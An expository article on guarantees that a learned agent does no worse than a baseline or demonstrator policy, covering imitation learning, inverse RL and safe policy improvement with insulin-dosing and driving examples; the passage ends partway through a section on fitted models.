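# No worse than the demonstrator: guarantees that bound a learned agent's regret against a baseline policy

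## What it means to be no worse than a demonstrator

A baseline-regret guarantee is a theorem that a learned agent, under stated conditions, does at least as well as some existing way of acting, up to a stated error. That existing way of acting is called the *baseline policy*, and it may be a human expert, a controller already in service, or the model from which training started. A baseline is a *demonstrator* if the agent knows it only through recordings, and a *mentor* if the agent can ask it to act or advise while the agent is running. In language model training, the usual term is *reference policy*. Such guarantees come from fields including imitation learning, offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed set of records) and AI safety, where the Hippocratic principle is a requirement of this kind.

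Insulin dosing after heart surgery is one example. Patients often have high blood glucose, which clinicians correct with insulin, hour by hour. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, while too much can lower it enough to cause arrhythmia, neurological damage or death. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a dosing system called GLUCOSE on the records of 5,228 such patients. The records show each patient's condition and the dose the clinicians gave, so the clinicians are the demonstrator.

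Each hour the system receives a *state* s, a list of more than 70 measurements such as recent glucose values and whether the patient is on a ventilator. It then picks an *action* a, here a dose of 0 to 10 units. A *policy* π is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Clinicians have one too, though nobody has written it down. The *reward* r scores the result. Desman and colleagues set it at +0.2 for glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL and let it fall in a straight line on either side, down to a floor of −1 at 70 and at 220. They also subtract a small penalty for large doses. The *return* J(π) is the expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ for each step of delay:

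J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With GLUCOSE's γ of 0.67, a patient who spends two hours in the target band and a third hour at 60 mg/dL earns 0.2 + 0.67 × 0.2 − 0.449 × 1, about −0.115, before the dose penalty. This is a *proxy reward*, a written or learned substitute for the *true reward*, which would express what clinicians and patients want but appears nowhere in the records.

An *optimal policy* π* has the highest return. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the *regret* of a policy π as its shortfall against that optimum, J(π*) − J(π). *Baseline regret*, J(π₀) − J(π), is the shortfall against a baseline policy π₀ instead. If it is zero or less, the agent is no worse than the baseline. On 649 patients from other hospitals, Desman and colleagues estimated the clinicians' return at −1.02 and GLUCOSE's at −0.63, for an estimated baseline regret of −0.39.

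That is an estimate from old records, and no patient received a dose that GLUCOSE chose. Frost and Harris (2026) warn in *Insulin4RL* that retrospective evaluation can make a harmful policy look beneficial, particularly when researchers group irregular events into fixed time windows, such as the one-hour windows GLUCOSE uses. Their dataset keeps 376,310 insulin decisions at the times they occurred. Better data improve the estimates, but a guarantee also needs an argument that the agent cannot do much worse than the clinicians.

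### Why the baseline is an easier target than the optimum

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which no agent without prior knowledge can guarantee low regret. One action leads permanently to Heaven, with a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads permanently to Hell, with a reward of 0 at every later step. The agent has no evidence about which is which. However it chooses its first action, it will end up in Hell with probability at least one half in one of the two possible worlds. Over 1,000 steps, its expected regret against the best policy in that world is at least about 500.

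Researchers who do prove bounds against the best policy avoid this problem by assumption, most often by assuming that the agent can start again. For a finite problem played in episodes, *Reinforcement Learning* gives the best achievable worst-case regret as roughly √(HSAT), for H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T steps in all. Regret therefore only doubles when the number of steps quadruples, so the average per step tends to zero. But the agent learns by trying actions whose results it does not know, and on a ward it cannot start again afterwards.

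If the agent has a recording of someone choosing between Heaven and Hell, it can make the same choice and have zero baseline regret in both worlds. Its regret is zero even if the demonstrator chose Hell, so meeting the criterion says little about how well the agent does when the baseline is poor. In general, the baseline is a policy available to the agent that meets the target in every world the agent might be in, whereas no such policy exists when the target is the optimum.

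Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, turn this into a method. It starts from a *confidence set*, which contains the models or rewards that the data have not ruled out at a chosen confidence level. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard way to build one, which is to estimate the environment from the records, bound the estimation error statistically, and keep every environment within the bounds. The set then contains the true environment with high probability. *Pessimism* means choosing the policy whose worst case over the set is best. Petrik and colleagues apply this to the gain over the baseline, so they choose the policy whose worst-case gain is largest.

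Suppose two models remain, and the baseline returns 5 under one and 3 under the other. A bold policy returns 9 and 2, so its gains over the baseline are 4 and −1. A cautious policy returns 6 and 4, a gain of 1 under both models. A pessimistic agent picks the cautious policy because it has the highest worst-case gain. Whatever the numbers, the chosen policy's worst-case gain cannot be negative, because the baseline is always a candidate and its gain is 0. The agent therefore does no worse than the baseline if the true environment is among the remaining models.

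Regret against the optimum equals the baseline's shortfall from the optimum plus the agent's regret against the baseline. The guarantee bounds only the second term, so an agent can meet it and still perform poorly if the baseline is poor. In one study that Desman and colleagues cite, for example, only 15% of patients had appropriate glucose control within the first day after cardiac surgery, so matching that care would be a modest achievement.

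### What a theorem has to settle

"No worse than the clinicians" leaves a good deal open. Chance is one matter. Records are a random sample, so the policy learned from them is random as well. A guarantee in expectation averages over samples. A high-probability guarantee has the form

Pr[J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is an admissible loss and δ the permitted chance of failure, the two quantities in which *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the problem. The probability runs over the datasets that one might have collected, not over patients. Neither form implies the other. A method that gains 1 on 90% of datasets and loses 5 on the rest comes out 0.4 ahead in expectation, yet it fails the high-probability test at δ = 0.05 with no loss allowed. A method that gains 0.1 on 96% of datasets and loses 10 on the other 4% passes that test, and is about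 0.3 behind in expectation.

The kind of bound needed also depends on when the agent learns. A hospital that trains a policy on old records before using it needs a bound only on the final policy, but an agent that learns while treating patients needs one that covers the whole learning period. Theorists usually sum the regret over T steps and try to show that the sum grows more slowly than T. For instance, a total of √T is 100 after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. Such a bound limits only the total, so it allows either 10,000 slight errors or one grave error early on.

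For serious errors, one can bound the probability of a specific bad event instead of the total reward. Plaut and colleagues do this by multiplying together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step and comparing the agent's product with the mentor's. Suppose the mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 per step and the agent with probability 0.999. The difference is only 0.0009 per step, but after 1,000 steps the mentor has a 90% chance of having avoided catastrophe and the agent has a 37% chance. They therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero as the horizon grows.

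Finally, the guarantee depends on which reward the comparison uses. Petrik and colleagues assume that the reward is known and only the environment is uncertain. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead study proxy rewards that differ from the true reward. One of their test environments simulates patients with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy reward emphasizes the cost of insulin and the true reward the patient's health. An agent can easily match the baseline on cost by giving too little insulin. It is safer to prove the guarantee for every reward in a class that contains the true one.

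The class of rewards cannot be too wide, though. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of its time, discounted if need be, that it spends in each state-action pair. The sum of the pairs' rewards, weighted by these shares, is the policy's return, scaled to an average per step. If the class contains all rewards, then for every reward R it also contains −R, so an agent that is never worse than the baseline can never be better either. It must have the same occupancy measure as the baseline. Every useful guarantee for an unknown reward therefore depends on some knowledge of what the true reward could be.

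### From the same start, or from where the agent now stands

Another choice changes the meaning of the result, though it hardly shows in the notation. Consider two states, Open and Trap. In Open, the agent earns 1 per step, whether it stays or jumps to Trap. In Trap, it earns 0 per step and can never leave. Over 100 steps, the demonstrator always stays in Open and earns 100, while an agent that jumps on the first step earns 1.

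In a *same-start comparison*, the agent and the demonstrator both start from Open and follow their own paths, and the agent's baseline regret is 99. A *current-state comparison* starts the demonstrator from the agent's current state and counts only what each earns afterward. From the second step on, the agent is in Trap, where the demonstrator would also earn nothing, so the agent's regret remains zero.

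Published theorems use both comparisons. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) adds up how far the agent's value falls short of the optimal policy's at each state the agent visits. With γ = 0.9 in the example, staying in Open forever is worth 10 and jumping is worth 1, so the jump adds 9 to the sum and every later step adds nothing. Over 1,000 steps the average regret is 0.009 and falling, which looks like successful learning. The same paper acknowledges that an agent with no restart can get stuck in bad states after its first few steps, and calls this a fundamental limitation of online learning in such problems. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent and mentor from the same start.

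Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, had found the same fault in a simpler setting, repeated choice among fixed options. Standard regret compares the player's loss with the loss another action would have brought given the player's actual history. They construct an environment in which one opening action brings a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the player does next. A player who opens with that action with probability p loses about pT over T rounds, yet has zero standard regret. They propose *policy regret*, which compares the player with an alternative played from the first round, and prove that no player can keep it small against every such environment. They also point out that standard regret creates a perverse incentive, because an algorithm can lower it by "learning how to make its competitors look bad", steering into situations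 where all the alternatives do badly as well.

Current-state comparison is still useful because a mentor can report what they would do in the current state, while nobody can observe what would have happened had the mentor acted from the start. The two comparisons also give similar results when the effects of mistakes fade. Arora and colleagues show that if losses depend only on the last few actions, a player whose standard regret grows as √T can be adapted, by holding each action for a block of rounds, so that its policy regret grows as T^(2/3). The effects of a slightly high dose of insulin may well fade in a few hours, but if an error causes lasting harm such as brain damage, only the same-start comparison includes that harm.

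### Equal averages and rare disasters

Even a same-start guarantee on the return applies only to an average. Suppose the clinicians keep every patient's glucose in range 80% of the time, with no comas, while the agent manages 80.1% for 999 patients in 1,000 and puts the remaining one into a coma, scored as 0%. The agent's average is 80.02%, so its baseline regret is negative even though it causes ten comas among 10,000 patients.

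The GLUCOSE reward allows trades of this kind. Because it never falls below −1, an hour at 25 mg/dL is penalised no more than an hour at 65. Leaving aside discounting and the dose penalty, an hour below 70 scores 1.2 less than an hour in the target band, and an agent can make up the difference by lowering glucose from about 187 to just under 180 for six hours. Desman and colleagues recognise that methods based on expected reward can underestimate rare events such as hypoglycaemia, and they trained GLUCOSE to model the whole distribution of outcomes. However, they chose the final model from 200 by its estimated mean return.

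A clinical trial can test "no worse than the physician" directly, and random assignment makes it a same-start comparison. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to a different AI dosing system or to senior physicians for five days. The trial's margin of 6 percentage points corresponds to ζ. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the AI system and 73.6% with the physicians. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 points, so its lower end was within the margin.

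No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 75 patients in the AI group, that result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. Physicians also reviewed each recommendation and adopted 752 of 760, so the trial tested the system together with a doctor who could overrule it. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) reviewed this trial and six others in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. They found glucose control comparable to conventional care and no increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but the samples were small (one trial had six participants) and follow-up was short. These findings are decent evidence about average outcomes but weak evidence about harms that affect one patient in a thousand.

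### Exact copying, and how to measure a departure from it

An agent that copies the baseline exactly has zero baseline regret under every version of the criterion above, so it meets the guarantee without improving on the baseline. A method therefore needs a second score. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports two: the *mistake rate*, the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline, and the *improvement rate*, the probability of returning one strictly better. Exact copying scores zero on both. The paper's method uses the baseline wherever it abstains, and it kept its error rate at or below 0.05 over more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data. The improvement rate shows how often the method still beats the baseline despite this caution.

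An agent can improve on the baseline only by departing from it, and the data have to support the departure. *Coverage* is how well the data represent the situations and actions that a new policy would produce. In the database behind GLUCOSE, 2.29% of doses were above 10 units an hour. An agent that favoured such doses would be relying on little evidence, and Desman and colleagues capped the dose at 10, partly for safety.

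The basic measure of departure is the *likelihood ratio*, the new policy's probability of an action (or of a whole trajectory) divided by the baseline's. Two common summaries build on it. *KL divergence* is the average logarithm of the ratio, and *χ² divergence* is the average of the ratio minus one, both averaged over what the new policy does. Suppose the new policy gives a large dose 10% of the time and a small dose otherwise:

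| Baseline's probability of the large dose | Likelihood ratio for the large dose | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.37 | 9.81 |

The large dose is ten times rarer under the baseline in the last row than in the row above it. KL divergence increases by a factor of about two and a half, and χ² by a factor of twelve. A limit on χ² is therefore much stricter than a limit on KL for actions that the baseline almost never takes, which are also the actions with the worst coverage.

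Either divergence can compare two policies' choices in a given state or their occupancy measures, and the two comparisons can give very different results. In the diabetes simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy whose doses are nearly the same as the baseline's in any one situation but slightly more likely to be low. The shortfalls add up, and the patient's typical glucose ends far outside the healthy range. Small differences can also matter when a model is trained only to copy. Frost and Harris trained a model purely to imitate the clinicians in their records, and its doses still differed from the clinicians' by 0.611 units an hour on average. We cannot tell from the size of the dose error alone whether such errors cancel or accumulate.

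## Learning from demonstrations when the reward is unknown

The most direct way to match a demonstrator is *behavioural cloning*, which means predicting what the demonstrator would do in each situation and then doing it. The model trains on recorded situations and actions, just as an image classifier trains on pictures and labels, and needs no reward. Unlike a classifier's mistakes, however, the model's mistakes change the situations it faces next. If it gives slightly too little insulin at noon, the patient's glucose will be higher at one o'clock, perhaps higher than any reading in the clinicians' records, and the model will then have no examples to copy.

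### How prediction errors become lost return

Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, bound the damage. Suppose the copy's action differs from the demonstrator's with probability at most ε at each of H steps, counting only situations that the demonstrator reaches, and the reward per step lies between 0 and R_max. Then

J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − 2√ε · H² · R_max

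The H² factor is easiest to understand when the demonstrator is deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation. The chance that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator at least once in H steps is at most εH. If they never disagree, their runs are identical. If they do, the learner loses at most the whole return, H·R_max. The expected loss is therefore at most εH²·R_max.

The square root appears because Syed and Schapire also allow demonstrators who vary their actions at random, while the copy always picks one action. If ε = 0.01, the demonstrator can depart from the copy's choice more than 10% of the time in at most a tenth of all situations, since otherwise the overall disagreement would exceed 0.01. In the remaining situations, the demonstrator departs at most 10% of the time. The two contributions add up to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is 2√ε, and no other cut-off gives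 a smaller sum.

For 24 hourly doses with R_max = 1, the permitted loss is below the largest possible return, 24, only if ε is below about 0.0004, so a model that gets one dose in a thousand wrong has no guarantee. Syed and Schapire improve the bound for good demonstrators to 4εH³·R_max plus the demonstrator's own shortfall from the optimum, so halving the error rate halves the first term. If an optimal demonstrator chooses between two actions by coin toss, both actions must be optimal. A copy that always chooses one of them loses nothing, even though it disagrees with the demonstrator half the time.

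Many researchers took the H² as a reason to prefer methods that query the demonstrator during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it partly reflects how the older analysis counts errors. They count whole trajectories and ask how likely the copy and the demonstrator are to disagree anywhere in a run. Until the first disagreement both are in the same situation, so for a deterministic demonstrator this probability is the same whichever of them is acting, and the drift into unfamiliar situations adds nothing. They train the copy with the log loss, which penalises it for giving a recorded action low probability and is also the usual loss for language models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

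J(π₀) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded trajectories, R the range of the total reward, and |Π| the number of policies the model could represent. With 1,000 policies, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, about 8,500 trajectories reduce the loss to 0.01, regardless of trajectory length. If each of the H steps can earn up to 1, R = H and the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H². In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to a fixed total, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not increase the regret.

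The result requires a model that can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, since a separate policy for each hour brings back the dependence on H². The demonstrator must also be deterministic. For a random demonstrator, the loss shrinks with 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. If every step carries reward, the number of trajectories needed also grows as H² again. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even if it can query the demonstrator during training. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), which studies a related family of methods, also finds that fast rates depend on the policy class and on how random the demonstrator is. Two doctors will often give the same patient different doses, so the slower rate is the relevant one for GLUCOSE's records.

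### Why an unrestricted reward forces matching

The cloning bounds hold for any reward within the stated range. Recall that if every reward is possible, only an agent with the demonstrator's own occupancy measure is never worse. A short calculation shows how much a departure can cost. Let d be the agent's occupancy measure minus the demonstrator's. Under a reward r, the agent's gain over the demonstrator, as an average per step, is

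Σ d(s,a) · r(s,a)

If r can be any function, it can be −d. The gain is then −Σ d², which is negative unless d is zero everywhere.

For rewards between −1 and 1, the worst case is a reward of −1 wherever the agent goes more often than the demonstrator and +1 wherever it goes less often. The agent's shortfall is then Σ|d|, where d is the difference between the agent's and the demonstrator's share of visits to each place. Suppose a demonstrator turns left half the time and the agent 60% of the time. If left earns −1 and right earns +1, the demonstrator averages 0 and the agent −0.2. Knowing that all rewards are positive does not reduce this gap, because each set of shares adds up to one, so adding a constant to every reward raises both returns equally.

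The agent can act differently from the demonstrator only in situations that it never reaches. Cloning the demonstrator is the best anyone can aim for without knowing anything about the reward.

### Matching features instead of actions

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. For a car, the features might be speed and clearance from other vehicles. The *feature expectations* μ(π) are the expected discounted totals of each feature under a policy π, so the policy's return is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same return whatever the weights, even if they never take the same action. With k features, the agent has to match only k numbers instead of one for every state-action pair.

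Suppose the demonstrator scores 0.6 on speed and 0.3 on clearance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the three other policies available, policy A scores (0.7, 0.35), policy B scores (0.9, 0.1), and a slow tailgater scores (0, 0). The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms builds a blend of policies, starting from any one policy, here the tailgater. It then repeats three steps. It sets the weights to the difference between the demonstrator's scores and the current blend's, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the blend in the proportion that brings the scores as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

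| Round | Weights on (speed, clearance) | Best policy | Scores of the blend | Distance from demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.30) | B | (0.63, 0.07) | 0.23 |
| 2 | (−0.03, 0.23) | A | (0.68, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| 3 | (−0.08, 0.02) | Tailgater | (0.62, 0.25) | 0.05 |

By round 3 the blend is faster than the demonstrator, so the algorithm puts a negative weight on speed and selects the tailgating policy again. The last step searches all blends of the policies found. Here it reaches (0.6, 0.3) exactly by driving like A on six trips in seven and tailgating on the seventh. A alone is faster than the demonstrator and keeps more distance, but the algorithm mixes in tailgating until the result is only as good as the demonstrator.

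None of the weights in the table need be the true ones. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the method on these terms: close feature expectations guarantee comparable performance even if the recovered reward is wrong. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, the difference in return is no larger than the distance between the two sets of feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng also prove that the number of rounds is limited, and that

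m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the demonstrator with probability 1 − δ. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 1 allowed on a return of at most 10, and δ = 0.05, that is about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and 166,000 for 100.

### What the agent gains from knowing the signs

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, noticed that this guarantee runs both ways, so the agent does almost as well as the demonstrator and also almost as badly. They add one assumption, that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. After reversing the bad ones, every true weight is zero or more, and the weights can be scaled to sum to 1. Learning then becomes a game in which the agent picks a policy, an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst against the demonstrator, and the agent maximises

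v* = max over π, min over w, of w·μ(π) − w·μ(π₀)

The value v* cannot be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same if the opponent chooses the reward first. The agent can then choose the best policy for that reward, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. The value is positive whenever some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature, as A does.

| Policy | Gain on speed | Gain on clearance | Worst case, no negative weights | Worst case, signs unknown |
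|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is safe for every non-negative weighting. B is better than the demonstrator only if speed carries at least 40% of the weight, and it loses 0.2 if only clearance counts. If the signs of the weights are unknown, slower might be better, in which case both A and B would do worse than the demonstrator, so only matching the demonstrator is safe. Syed and Schapire show that this holds in general. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but doing so for every feature makes v* zero, and the agent can again only match the demonstrator.

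Their algorithm plays the game in rounds. It begins with equal weights, computes the best policy for them, and compares its feature expectations with the demonstrator's. It then shifts weight away from the features on which the policy is furthest ahead, and repeats. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. In the example, equal weights give A 0.525 and B 0.5, so the algorithm picks A. A's lead over the demonstrator is larger on speed, so weight moves to clearance, which increases A's advantage over B, and A wins every round. After enough rounds and demonstrations, the return is at least J(π₀) + v* − ε with high probability. The number of demonstrations needed also grows much more slowly with the number of features. With the settings above, and ignoring smaller approximation errors, it is about 10,800 for 10 features and 14,900 for 100. Syed and Schapire believe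 the same reduction applies to Abbeel and Ng's method.

The experiments compared Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm with the game-playing algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway, using features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, hitting them 1.1 times a second. The feature-matching algorithm reproduced this exactly, while the game-playing algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road every second. The feature-matching algorithm copied this too, but the game-playing algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures. It behaved the same way with no demonstrator at all, so its safety in this case came from the features rather than the demonstrations.

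The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the list of features. If the best weighted sum of features still misses the true reward by up to 0.1 per step, then with γ = 0.9 the guarantee has to allow an extra loss of 2 on a return of at most 10. For example, a car can meet a guarantee based on speed, collisions and lanes but still make its passengers sick. Both algorithms also need a model of the environment to compute the best policy for a given reward. Without one, Syed and Schapire suggest estimating a model from the demonstrations and treating every rarely visited state-action pair as leading to a dead end, which keeps the agent close to what the demonstrator did.

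### When the agent cannot do what the demonstrator did

These arguments assume that the agent can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, but often it cannot. Suppose half the patients on a ward have just eaten. The clinicians give those patients 4 units of insulin and the others none, but the records omit meals. A perfect clone of the recorded behaviour gives 4 units to half the patients at random, so a quarter of all patients get insulin on an empty stomach. Its recorded states and actions still have the same distribution as the clinicians'. The proof about matching fails because the reward depends on something outside the recorded state. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as *unobserved confounding* and notes that standard results on matching an expert's performance do not settle how to imitate under it.

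In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study the broader case where a learner cannot reproduce the demonstrator, such as a car that cannot read a traffic officer's hand signals or a robot whose joints differ from a person's. They use the same game as Syed and Schapire, with a general class of rewards, but the agent can no longer choose the demonstrator's policy, so the value of the game can fall below zero. They prove that if the agent knows how the environment responds, its loss is at most 3/(1−γ) times the smallest achievable difference in occupancy, plus a sampling error. More demonstrations do not reduce the first term, which is 0.6 on a return of at most 10 when γ = 0.9 and the difference is 0.02.

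The agent then has to learn which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it can learn this only by acting. For example, a robot that cannot land a backflip gains nothing by copying the first half of the demonstrator's. In simulated control tasks, they found that practising from situations a feasible policy would reach worked better than practising from situations the demonstrator reached.

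### A small class of rewards in place of a small class of policies

Many tasks have many correct answers. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in method, wording and punctuation, and cloning tries to reproduce the frequency of every variant. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) treat supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model trains on good example answers, as such a problem. They drop Foster and colleagues' assumption that the demonstrator belongs to a small class of policies, put no limit on the demonstrator, and assume instead that the true reward, the rule for scoring an answer, belongs to a known finite class ℛ. In the extreme case where every answer is correct, the agent needs no data to match the demonstrator's reward, but if the supply of questions is unlimited, no amount of data would let it clone the demonstrator's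 choices.

Maximum-likelihood training, the usual method, can fail under this assumption. Suppose there are two candidate rewards, a strict one that accepts only the answer 0 and a lenient one that accepts both 0 and 1. The strict one is true, so the demonstrator always answers 0, and both candidates fit the data perfectly. If the learner chooses among all policies that are correct under either candidate, it may answer 1 to every question it has not seen, although 0 is correct under both. Its score can then be arbitrarily close to zero.

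Joshi and colleagues give an algorithm that hedges in this way. Each candidate reward starts with a weight of 1, and the agent gives the answer with the most total weight behind it. It then sees the demonstrator's answer, but is never told whether its own was right. If the demonstrations are always correct, it deletes every candidate under which the demonstrator's answer is wrong, and doubles the weight of every remaining candidate under which its own answer is wrong. The total weight never rises, because the agent chose the answer with the most weight. The true reward's weight doubles with each mistake, so after M mistakes 2^M is at most |ℛ|, the number of candidates. With 1,024 candidates the agent makes at most 10 mistakes, whereas a plain majority vote among the surviving candidates can lead to hundreds.

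For demonstrators who are sometimes wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights more gently. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Δ is an upper limit on the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible answers. With m demonstrations, the baseline regret is at most of order

√(Δ · log|ℛ| / m) + log|ℛ| / m

For 1,000 candidate rewards, 100,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the paper's constants give a limit of about 0.0015 for a perfect demonstrator and 0.045 for one who falls 0.1 short. Setting Δ to 1 makes the limit valid for any demonstrator, but it then shrinks at the slower rate of 1/√m.

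This is a strong result about how much data the agent needs, but it does not make the algorithm practical to run. For a reward model with N parameters of 32 bits each, log|ℛ| is at most 32N, which is manageable, but the algorithm as written stores a separate weight for each of up to 2^(32N) candidate reward models. The theorem also treats a whole answer as a single action. It extends to several steps if the environment responds deterministically, as it does when a model writes text, but patients' responses are not deterministic.

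### Weighing rewards by how plausible they are

A worst case over a class of rewards gives far-fetched rewards as much weight as likely ones. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) ranked three driving policies by their worst-case difference in feature counts from one demonstration of safe driving. A policy that kept to the right-hand lane and hit nobody came last, behind one that deliberately rammed other cars, because collisions were rare and the choice of lane affected every step.

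Their alternative is Bayesian. It assumes that the demonstrator is more likely to take more valuable actions, with a parameter c that sets how reliably they do so, and uses the demonstrations to sample plausible rewards. For each sampled reward, it computes how far the policy falls short of the best one. The bound is a high percentile of these shortfalls, called the *value at risk*, with a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 sampled rewards, the 961st smallest shortfall is a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile. On the highway, this method ranked the careful policy first and the ramming one last.

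The bound limits regret against the optimum, so it also limits regret against the baseline, though a little loosely. In 200 random grid worlds, the average bound from a single demonstration was 0.94, compared with 142.59 for an older bound based on work by Syed and Schapire. No policy in those worlds could lose more than 10, so the older bound was uninformative, and it would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The new bound held in 98% of cases.

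That reliability depended on c. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time and the researchers set c to 50, which treats the demonstrations as nearly perfect, the bound often fell below the true loss. Values of c between 1 and 10 worked well. The 95% applies to the sampled rewards and so depends on the assumptions behind them, whereas the worst-case bounds hold for every reward in the class.

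A percentile also does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Suppose that, in the driving example, the demonstrations leave a 90% chance that the weights on speed and clearance are (0.8, 0.2) and a 10% chance that they are (0.1, 0.9). B then does better than the demonstrator by 0.20 in the likely case and worse by 0.15 in the other. Its value at risk at the 90% level is a gain of 0.20, which does not reflect the possible loss. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, averages over the worst 10% of outcomes, so B's CVaR is −0.15. A gains 0.09 in the likely case and 0.055 in the other, so its CVaR is 0.055.

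Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, build this measure into training. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ · (average gain) + (1 − λ) · (CVaR of the gain)

where the gain can be the return itself or the return minus the demonstrator's. The setting λ decides how much the average counts. In the example B has the better average, 0.165 against 0.087, and BROIL switches from A to B when λ passes about 0.72. For a known environment with finitely many states, the problem is a linear program, and a laptop solves it for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

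When λ = 0 and the demonstrator is the reference, a form of the no-worse guarantee holds for the same reason as in Petrik and colleagues' method. If the agent can copy the demonstrator, the best policy's CVaR cannot be negative. That policy may still do worse than the demonstrator under particular rewards in the tail. When λ is above 0, the guarantee no longer holds, because a high average can offset a bad tail, as it does when BROIL picks B.

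Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a small grid of white and red cells, with one demonstration that stayed on white and so left it unclear how bad red was. Using 2,000 sampled rewards, the baseline-regret version avoided red entirely at λ = 0 and took shortcuts through it as λ rose. It beat a max-min method and a risk-neutral one on both average return and CVaR. But the researchers scored every method on the same sampled rewards that BROIL had optimised, so BROIL was bound to do best on the objective it maximised. The comparison shows how much worse the other methods do if the sample is right, but it cannot test whether the sample is right. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

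*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends BROIL to continuous states and actions and to unknown dynamics. Its algorithm improves a policy in small steps. The part of each step that improves CVaR uses only the sampled rewards under which the policy currently does worst. The algorithm outperformed other imitation methods when the demonstrations were ambiguous. But small steps on a neural network may not find the best policy, so the argument that CVaR cannot be negative no longer applies.

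## Improving on a baseline from recorded data

Behavioural cloning and feature matching are ways to learn when the reward is unknown. But the records often include the reward or a formula for it, as they did for the designers of GLUCOSE. How the environment responds is still uncertain, because the records show only what followed the actions the baseline took. *Safe policy improvement* is the task of using such records to find a policy no worse than the baseline.

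### How a fitted model misleads

The obvious method is to estimate how often each action leads to each next state, then compute the best policy for the estimated environment. This can produce a very bad policy when some actions have few records, because the optimisation favours actions the model overestimates. Suppose the usual treatment works for half of all patients, with thousands of cases on record. Twenty alternatives each work for 30% of patients, and doctors have tried each of them twice. The chance that at least one of the twenty worked both times is about 85%. The fitted model would give such a treatment a 100% success rate, and the optimised policy would prescribe it to everyone.

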